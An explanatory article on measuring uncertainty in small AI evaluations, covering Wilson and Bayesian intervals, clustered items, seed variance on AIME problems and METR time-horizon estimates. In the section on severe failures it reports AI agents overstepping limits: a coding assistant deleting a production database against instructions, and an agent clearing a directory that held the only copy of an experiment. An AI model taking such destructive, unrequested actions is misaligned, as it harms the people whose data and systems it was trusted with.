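# What an AI evaluation of 20 to 50 items can and cannot show: margins of error, small gaps and rare severe failures

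## Why evaluations are often small, and the two questions put to them

An evaluation of an AI system is an exam made up of questions, tasks or prompts, called items. Each attempt by the system at an item is a run. A grader decides whether the run succeeded. The grader can be a short program that compares the answer with a key, a second language model that applies a list of criteria, or a human expert. The score is usually the share of items on which the system succeeded, so 21 successes on 30 items give a score of 70%. A benchmark is an evaluation that its makers publish so that other people can test their own systems on the same items.

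Some items, such as a multiple-choice question about chemistry, take a second to answer. Others take hours because the system under test is an agent, a language model that works in steps, reading files, running commands, looking at the results and deciding what to do next. Agents are harder to grade because there is more to check than a final answer. For example, an agent that books flights may tell the customer at the end that the flight is booked. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines the outcome in this case as whether a reservation exists in the database.

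Many AI evaluations have only about 20 to 50 items, or are split into groups of that size when people read the results. These are small samples from which to draw general conclusions.

### Why there are so few items

Earlier benchmarks held hundreds or thousands of questions, many of a kind that current models answer easily. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a move to smaller and more specialised tests. The main cause is cost. Law students and experienced attorneys labelled the 510 contracts in CUAD at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a document. More than 60 mathematicians collaborated on the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath. MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle. LiveBench, which is frequently updated, averages 55 questions per task, and the AIME, an American school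 mathematics competition also used to test models, has 15 problems.

Tasks for agents are also laborious to build and slow to run. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that every hand-made task needs a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader that can give partial credit. Their benchmark has grown from 46 tasks to 77, and a procedure that automates much of the construction produced 30 of the 31 new ones. Each run can last up to three hours, so running one model once on every task can take up to 231 hours of agent time.

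Running the model also costs money. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over a related benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. These sums are small for a large laboratory but significant for a team that wants to test every change it makes.

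Human grading is also slow and expensive, and some work is hard to grade any other way. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compare the model's product directly with a human's. The full set has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, so a result for any one occupation rests on only 30 tasks, or five in the smaller "gold" subset.

Large benchmarks often become small ones when their items are divided into groups. FrontierMath's problems fall into 23 categories, with an average of about 13 problems each, and some categories have fewer than three. CUAD's contracts fall into 25 types, with about 20 contracts each. METR (2026), a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, uses 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and tasks of that length are needed to challenge the newest models. METR has measured how long people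 take on only five of those 31; the other times are estimates. Bowyer and colleagues argue that analysts should treat each sub-task separately, because questions on different subjects are not interchangeable. The relevant sample size is then the number of items in each category.

Checking a test for errors can shrink it further. The airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' bookings and refunds, had 50 tasks. Reviewers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used the other 26 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

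Some teams also start small on purpose. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with "20-50 simple tasks drawn from real failures" rather than waiting for hundreds, because changes early in an agent's development often have large, obvious effects that a small sample can detect. The guide adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder evaluations to detect smaller effects. This advice seems right for early development, but it doesn't justify ranking two finished products that score three points apart on 30 tasks.

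Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend starting with more examples than Anthropic does. They want developers to look at 100 records of user sessions, annotate at least the first 30 without help from an AI, and build a permanent test set, which often grows to 100 items or more. Their aim is to find the different kinds of failure, so developers should keep reading until new sessions reveal no new ones, whereas Anthropic's figure is for noticing whether a change helped.

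### The items as a sample

A hospital that tests a system on 30 medical questions wants to know how well it will do on the questions its doctors ask next year. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the usual approach of supposing that the evaluator drew the items at random from a vast, unseen set of possible items, which he calls a super-population. The system's true rate is the share of successes it would have over that whole set, and its score on the 30 items is an estimate of that rate.

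If a system's true rate is 70% and five evaluators each give it a different 30-item test from the same larger set, the expected result is 21 correct answers. The evaluators may get 22, 18, 24, 20 and 21, or 73%, 60%, 80%, 67% and 70%, even though the system has not changed and none of them has made a mistake. The evaluator who got 60% happened to pick more questions that the system cannot answer. By chance, only about one test in six gives exactly 21 correct answers, while about one in six gives 80% or more and about one in six gives 60% or less. The range that covers 95% of such tests runs from 17 correct answers to 26, or from 57% to 87%.

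The standard error measures this scatter. It is the typical distance between a score and the true rate that arises from chance alone, about eight percentage points in the example. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the results by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The margin of error is half the width of that interval, around 16 points here, and is the number that follows "plus or minus" in an opinion poll. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds, but Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread it as the probability that a particular interval contains the true rate. They also show that the most familiar formula for the interval works badly on small samples.

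Real data scatter in the same way. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly took random subsets of 50 to 500 examples from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The same model's accuracy varied widely between small subsets, and varied less as the subsets grew. SemEval-2020 Task 1, a contest in detecting words whose meaning has changed over time, used 37 English words, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) points out that a middling score on so few words is compatible with a wide range of performance over all the words the organisers might have chosen.

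Sometimes the 30 items are all that matters. A team checking whether last month's 30 bugs have come back isn't sampling from a larger set, so the only chance variation in its result is between runs. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed items benchmark accuracy, and performance across the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score mean generalized accuracy, whether or not they know it. Its intervals are wider because they include the uncertainty from which items were selected. According to *New Report*, the announcement of the work by NIST, the US standards institute, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

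A harder problem is that evaluators rarely draw items at random. Experts write what occurs to them, or what they expect models to get wrong. Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks come from real failures, which makes them good for checking repairs but a poor guide to the agent's usual performance. METR had a similar problem when it revised its task set and enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate of the length of task that GPT-5 can handle rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models were the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised tasks and to noise, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates still fell inside the old confidence intervals, which shows how wide those intervals were. METR concludes that evaluators have to define the distribution of tasks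 they mean to measure. A confidence interval doesn't account for the error that comes from drawing items from the wrong distribution.

### The average and the severe failure

People use an evaluation of this size to ask how well a system performs on average and whether it ever fails severely. A severe failure is an output or action so harmful that even one occurrence matters, whatever the average score. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database, although its instructions forbade it.

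A high average does not answer both questions, because it only loosely limits how often a system fails severely. If 97% of uses succeed, severe failures can make up at most 3%, provided the grader counts every severe act as a failure. But 3% would be far too high a rate for deleting databases.

An average score often does not reveal severe failures. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 records of agents working on software, computer-use and science tasks and flagged 65 unsafe actions. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and some happened in runs that had passed. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find and went on to complete its task. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The count of 65 is uncertain,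 because a keyword search proposed the candidates and language models judged them, and the two judges disagreed more on this than on the study's other judgements. But an exact count isn't needed to show that a harmful run that passes is counted as a success in the average.

Even when the grader catches the harm, the average counts it the same as any other failure. Suppose two agents each succeed on 27 of 30 tasks, so both score 90%. The first fails three times because it writes dates in the wrong format. The second makes that mistake twice and once deletes the customer's files. Rabanser and colleagues criticize success rates in general for this. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in any average.

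Rabanser and colleagues do compute a separate safety score, but it has the same weakness. They multiply the share of tasks on which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those breaches, and subtract the result from 1. A high-severity breach counts as 1 and a low-severity breach as 0.25. An agent that does something disastrous on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor breach on 4% of them. Only the breakdown of breaches by severity, which they also report, distinguishes the two.

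Severe failures are even harder to detect when they are rare. One that occurs once in 500 uses lowers the true rate by a fifth of a percentage point, too little to detect when the standard error is eight points, and most 30-item tests would not contain a single case. If one did appear, the score would drop by about three points, well within the noise, but the answer to whether the system fails severely would change from "not seen" to "yes". A company that used the system 10,000 times should expect about 20 such failures.

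## The margin of error around one score: a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions

In December 2023 LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, released four small tests of how well language models use tools. In one of them, the agent has to type a given word and then stop. It has 26 tools, each of which types one letter of the alphabet, so for "cat" it must call the tools for c, a and t in that order. The words range from "a" to "communication", and LangChain's *Typewriter*, the documentation for the task, measures their difficulty by their length. The company expected the task to be trivial for strong models, but some of them made mistakes. LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023) describes a run in which GPT-4 had to type "aaaa" and typed four more letters instead of stopping after the first four.

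The test has 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues redrew the error bars for its published results using several methods, to show how the usual method performs on a real benchmark of this size.

### The usual formula

Suppose the agent's true success rate is p. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the average is p. A success is 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a failure is p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

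The variances of independent items add up, so the number of successes on n items has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The score is the number of successes divided by n, so its variance is n × p(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance, √(p(1 − p)/n).

The last step uses the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the single results look like. On a bell curve, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Nobody knows the true rate, so the evaluator puts the observed score in its place and gets the usual 95% confidence interval:

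score ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is largest when the score is 50%.

| Items | Margin at a score of 50% | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±18 | ±13 |
| 30 | ±18 | ±14 | ±11 |
| 40 | ±15 | ±12 | ±9 |
| 50 | ±14 | ±11 | ±8 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±8 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 | ±2 |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the items only halves the margin. At a score of 50%, going from 20 items to 80 reduces it from 22 points to 11. Early additions help most, since going from 20 items to 50 removes eight points and the next 50 items remove only four more. A margin of five points requires about 385 items, and a margin of three points requires about 1,070.

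### Where the formula breaks

On another of LangChain's tests, which asks about three linked tables of users, places and foods, GPT-4 answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a score of 95% ± 10 points, or a range from 85% to 105%, even though no score can exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues give the condition under which a limit of the interval falls outside the possible range. Any test of 20 to 50 items meets it when the system has one to three failures or one to three successes. Good systems often fail only one to three items on small tests, so this happens often.

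If the agent gets all 20 items right, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the margin of error. The formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which would mean that 20 questions left no uncertainty about the agent's accuracy. The margin is also zero if the agent gets every item wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals with limits outside the range 0% to 100% in the results of real models on LangChain's 20 items and on 15 competition mathematics problems.

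These absurd cases are part of a wider problem. The formula estimates the scatter from the observed score, so a lucky score near 100% makes the scatter look smaller than it is and the interval too narrow. This can lower coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true rate. For a system with a true rate of 50% on a 20-item test, the usual 95% interval has a coverage of 96%, which is fine. At a true rate of 90%, coverage is only 88%, mainly because one test in eight comes out perfect and gets an interval of no width. At 97%, more than half of all tests come out perfect, and coverage falls to 46%.

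### Three intervals that work better

The best-known fix dates from 1927 and is named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. Its interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. The standard error is calculated separately for each possible true rate, rather than once from the observed score.

If an agent types 16 of the 20 words correctly, it scores 80%, and the Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 58% to 92%. The limits are the true rates that put 80% exactly 1.96 standard errors away. At a true rate of 58.4%, the standard error is 11 points, and 1.96 times that is 21.6 points, the distance from 58.4% to 80%. At 91.9%, the standard error is only 6.1 points, so the upper limit is closer to 80%. The interval extends further below the score than above it because a high true rate leaves less room for scatter.

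Solving for the two limits gives a formula short enough for a spreadsheet. With s successes and f failures on n items, the 95% interval is

(s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(s × f/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

The interval is centred on the score the agent would have had with about two more successes and two more failures. This moves the centre towards 50%, keeps the limits between 0% and 100%, and gives even a perfect score an interval wider than zero.

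The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 16 or more successes out of 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 16 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate. Because successes come in whole numbers, the method can't hit 95% exactly, so it gives a wider interval to avoid falling below that level. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for ordinary use.

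The Beta posterior comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a judgement about how plausible each possible true rate is before the test and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, then after s successes and f failures the plausibility follows a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The middle 95% of that distribution is called a credible interval. Given the starting judgement, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, a claim people wrongly make about confidence intervals.

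| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% | 58% to 92% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 99.9% | 76% to 99% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% | 66% to 90% | 67% to 89% |

Wilson and the Beta posterior agree to within a point here, although the first is a frequentist method and the second is Bayesian. The choice of method matters most for GPT-4's score of 19 out of 20. The usual formula gives a lower limit of 85%, but the better methods give about 76%, so the true failure rate could be nearly one in four.

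### How far off is the usual formula?

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation, which let them set the true rates themselves. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 tests. They then computed an interval for each test by each method and counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true rate. They ran the procedure five times to check that the results were stable.

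The usual intervals contained the true rate less often than labelled at every small sample size. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from Wilson's method and the Beta posterior contained it about as often as labelled at all sizes.

The bootstrap, which many evaluators use by default, also performed poorly. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much their averages vary. Resampling can't produce an outcome that is absent from the observed results. If an agent succeeds on all 20 questions, every resample contains 20 successes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

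These averages depend on the true rates the researchers chose to simulate, and the Beta posterior had an advantage because it assumes the same even spread of rates that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the true rates from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 83%, while the method still assumed an even spread. Its intervals then tended to be too wide, though less so with more items, and its coverage generally still did not fall below that of the usual formula. Wilson's method needs no prior assumption about the true rate. By direct calculation for 20 items, its interval contains a true rate of 50% or 90% in 96% of tests, and a true rate of 97% in 98% of tests.

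Miller, however, recommends the usual formula. He says it applies to any evaluation with a large number of questions and scores of finite variance, and he considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity of interest is complicated. The smallest benchmark in his examples, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems. At that size, the usual formula and Wilson give similar intervals. For 137 successes out of 164, the usual formula gives 78% to 89% and Wilson gives 77% to 88%.

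The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend reporting a measure of uncertainty with every score, and both accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of items. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a minimum number of items for using the formula safely, because that depends on the case. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large tests, so nobody needs to know the minimum. That seems right, and for a pass-or-fail score on 20 to 50 items there is no good reason to prefer the usual formula to Wilson's.

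For 16 successes out of 20, Wilson's interval is still 34 percentage points wide, compared with 35 for the usual one. Wilson's method puts the interval in a better place, but only more items can make it much shorter.

### Bars that look half as wide as they should

The error bars on LangChain's charts extend one standard error in each direction, according to the formula the company published. A 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

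Reporting a score with a margin of one standard error is common, and it misleads readers. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that a bar of one standard error either way has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, while people read it as close to certain. Such a bar is about half as long as a 95% interval. He found that Google DeepMind reported results with one standard error, and that Scale AI printed a "plus or minus" without explaining it. Of the reports he came across, only METR's plotted 95% intervals.

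The 68% figure is too high for small tests. If a system's true rate is 90%, bars of one standard error on a 20-item test contain that rate only 48% of the time. GPT-4's bar for its score of 19 out of 20 would run from 90% to just under 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

LangChain concluded from its error bars that most of the closed models scored within each other's error bounds on the single-tool version of the typing test. It also said that Claude 2.1 was within GPT-4's bounds on three of the four tests but seemed to lag on the questions about tables. Doubling the bars doesn't change the findings of "no clear difference", since bars that already overlapped will overlap more. The apparent lag needs to be rechecked, and comparing two systems properly takes a different calculation from comparing their bars.

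### Scores on a scale

Many evaluations grade answers on a scale instead of as successes or failures. A judge may give each answer a mark from 1 to 10, or a program may award credit for each part of a task. The standard error of the average mark is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the marks, which measures how far marks typically lie from the average.

With few answers, the estimated standard deviation, s, is itself uncertain. The t interval allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a slightly larger number, which is 2.09 for 20 answers, 2.05 for 30 and 2.01 for 50. If a judge marks 30 answers and the marks have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√30, or 0.37, and the margin is 2.05 times that, about ±0.75. An average of 7.0 then has an interval from about 6.25 to 7.75. Using 1.96 would have given ±0.72, so the correction is small with 30 answers.

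Marks can give an evaluator more information than pass or fail does. On a scale from 0 to 100, the margin for the average mark is 7.5 points, while a pass-or-fail score of 70% on 30 items has a margin of 16 under the usual formula. Miller noticed that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the pass-or-fail formula to scores that could take fractional values, which made its error bars too wide. But the narrower margin describes only the average mark this judge would give over more answers of the same kind. If the judge is too generous by a whole point, the interval will be too high, and the calculation won't show the error.

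The t interval also works badly when marks cluster at one end of the scale. If 28 of 30 answers get a 10, the marks are almost like pass-or-fail results, and if all 30 do, the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals on pass-or-fail results when comparing two systems. The intervals had better coverage than the usual ones but were too wide to be useful on the smallest tests.

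Some scores aren't averages. The F1 score, common in tests where a system has to find things such as clauses in a contract, combines the share of the system's finds that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. Suppose that in 30 documents a system finds 12 clauses correctly, raises 3 false alarms, misses 4 clauses and correctly passes over 11 documents. Its F1 is 77%, and the standard approximation gives a margin of 16 points. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow. Their alternative is to draw a few thousand plausible sets of the four underlying rates, given the four counts, compute F1 for each set and take the middle 95%.

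### When 50 items are worth 23

The analysis so far assumes that the items are independent. But evaluators often write items in groups, because it takes less work to ask five questions about one document than to find five documents, or to write one template and change the names and numbers. A system that misunderstands the document is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong.

Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the average:

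design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two items from the same group. If ρ is 0, the items can be treated as independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all items in a group have the same result, so the design effect is m and each group counts as a single item. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

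If 50 items are made from 10 templates, five from each, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and the effective sample size is 50/2.2, or about 23. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is 21 points instead of the 14 that the usual formula gives for 50 items.

An evaluator who can afford 50 more items should write them from new templates. Adding ten templates with five items each doubles the effective sample size to 45. Adding five items to each of the ten existing templates raises it only to 27, and no number of extra items from those templates can raise it above 33.

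If ρ is unknown, Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect of grouping from the results. It starts with the usual variance and adjusts it for every pair of items in the same group. A pair adds to the variance if both results are on the same side of the average, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. Miller applied this to Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. The correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and by 1.88 on MGSM, where each of 250 mathematics problems appears in ten languages. The factor was 1.10 on RACE-H, a set of school reading tests with only three or four questions per passage. Under the design effect formula, MGSM's factor implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example above is realistic.

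Miller's correction, however, needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped tests and found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals with the wrong coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one had the right coverage at all sizes. It gives each group its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and estimates both from the results. A simpler but rougher option for 10 templates is to average the scores within each template and compute a t interval from the 10 averages. In the example, this gives a margin of about 24 points.

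It isn't always obvious which items belong to the same group. LangChain's 20 words are more or less separate items for a claim about typing words, but they are all variations on one task for a claim about using tools. This matters because a model's relative performance can differ between tasks. In LangChain's other tests, GPT-4 had the best score on the questions about tables, yet seemed to do worse than the older GPT-3.5 on arithmetic with altered rules. Adding 200 more words to type would have narrowed the error bar on the typing score without revealing that difference.

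### The items that bear on the claim

METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows the same difficulty on a much larger test, with 228 tasks mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expresses a model's result as a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

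In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and long tasks are the ones that would distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 50. A model this capable will solve nearly all the one-hour tasks in either case. If a model solved three of five long tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on tasks of that kind would run from 23% to 88%.

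METR runs every task six times, which gives 30 results on those five tasks, but runs of the same task are related too. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 0.67, and the 30 runs would give about as much information as seven independent items.

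METR now warns on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gives a similar reason for not publishing the length of task that models complete 99% of the time. Measuring that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. When METR enlarged its task set, it more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, and the intervals for recent models narrowed significantly.

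The shorter tasks contribute to the estimate only through the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. That is mildly reassuring for long tasks, but there are so few of them that the line is weakly tested at the lengths that matter for Mythos Preview's estimate.

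The human times are also uncertain, but METR's interval treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that it widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If the measured times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a single blog post with code written mostly by AI, but adding tasks would not remove a systematic error in the human times.

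In November, METR published newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they include tasks far longer than those in the original suite. The Mythos Preview estimate lacked such tasks. Their lengths are estimates, so the new horizons will depend more on how well METR can judge the time a person would need for work that takes days or weeks.

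## Scores that change from run to run: the 30 problems of the AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students and a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It has two versions a year, each with 15 new problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it and a guess is almost always wrong. For these reasons, a year's 30 problems became a standard test of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score.

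The strongest models have had little room for improvement on the AIME for some time. In April 2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) listed scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of 92% on the 2024 problems and 86.7% on the 2025 problems. Models have become much stronger since, so today's best can differ by only a few problems on this test. The AIME is still useful for research on small open models. Qwen3-8B scored about 18% on the 2025 and 2026 problems in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used them to study training methods.

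### The same model, run again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The draws depend on a starting number called a seed, so changing the seed can change the answer. A chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and one different draw near the beginning can lead to a different result.

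In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using 20 different seeds for each model. The same model's score varied by up to 15 points across seeds, and by up to 13 points on 40 problems from the AMC, another school competition.

The paper's text describes a spread of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but 15 can't be right for the AIME. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation between runs is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, reached only if the model has a 50% chance on every problem. The paper's own results table, based on ten runs per model, shows AIME standard deviations of 8.9 points or less, mostly between 3 and 7. The 15 points are probably the distance between high and low runs.

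Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model would differ by three or more problems about a quarter of the time.

Larger models' scores also vary from run to run. Abdin and colleagues ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025. The scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranged from 30% to 70%, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. The standard deviations were 5.8 and 4.9 points, respectively. The ranges come from smoothed curves, so their ends are approximate, and a range tends to widen with more runs.

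Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but five runs are too few to compare models with similar scores. Abdin and colleagues warn that two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. Their standard deviations are consistent with this warning. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, five-run averages have a standard deviation of 5.8/√5, or about 2.6 points, and two such averages will differ by more than 7 points about 5% of the time.

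Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. The developers they surveyed had used from 1 to 64 runs for their AIME scores.

Scores can vary with hardware and temperature as well as with the seed. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Each score was an average over several seeds. If they used their usual ten, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores, so the hardware probably had a real effect, though one smaller than 8 points. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points.

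### Claimed gains on re-testing

Many research teams had trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further by reinforcement learning and reported higher AIME scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the resulting models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs for each. Their results for four of the models are below, with the standard deviation between single runs in brackets.

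| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% (4.8) | 22.3% (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% (6.0) | 21.3% (4.2) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% (7.7) | 22.7% (5.6) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% (4.6) | 24.7% (6.5) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% (6.6) | 30.3% (4.3) |

The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points on the AIME and two other tests. On re-testing, the gains on AIME 2024 were between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Run noise gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so these gains could easily be due to chance. On re-testing, DeepScaleR still gained about 8 points on both years' problems, and it also improved on other tests.

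The Open-RS developers averaged 32 answers per problem, according to Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey, so run noise is very unlikely to have produced a 10-point gain. Differences in settings, or in how the starting model was scored, are more plausible explanations.

Repeated runs on one set of problems can't settle whether a gain will carry over to another set, as the results for two other models show. LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 20.7% on the 2024 problems. LIMR scored 30.7% and Oat-Zero-7B 28.0%, gains far too large to be run noise in ten-run averages. On the 2025 problems, those gains disappeared. The starting model scored 8.7%, LIMR 7.8% and Oat-Zero-7B 8.8%.

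Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the training had suited the models to the older problems. Developers can cause this without training on the problems. Abdin and colleagues, for instance, used AIME 2024 scores to choose which version of their model to keep, which makes the 2025 problems a fairer test of it. The 2025 problems were also harder for these models, which may have hidden some improvement. Either way, ten runs established only that the models improved on 30 particular problems.

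### Item noise and run noise

Miller separates two sources of chance variation. Let x be the model's probability of solving a given problem, perhaps 0.95 for an easy one and 0.1 for a hard one. Item noise comes from the choice of problems and depends on Var(x), the variance of x across all the problems the exam might have contained. Run noise comes from random sampling as the model answers. For one problem, its variance is σ² = x(1 − x), and E[σ²] is the average of this variance over all the possible problems.

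If the model answers each of n problems K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

The standard error is the square root. More problems reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second.

In Miller's example, difficulty is evenly spread, so x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 30 problems and one run, the variance is (1/12 + 1/6)/30 = 1/120, and the standard error is 9.1 points, the same as the usual formula gives for a score of 50%.

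| Runs | Answers to grade | Standard error for all problems of this kind | Standard error for these 30 problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 60 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 120 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 480 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.3 | 0 |

Running the test four times reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 6.5, but another twelve runs reduce it by less than one point more, and no number of runs can bring it below 5.3. More runs give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to solve these 30 problems, but no information about other problems the organisers might have set.

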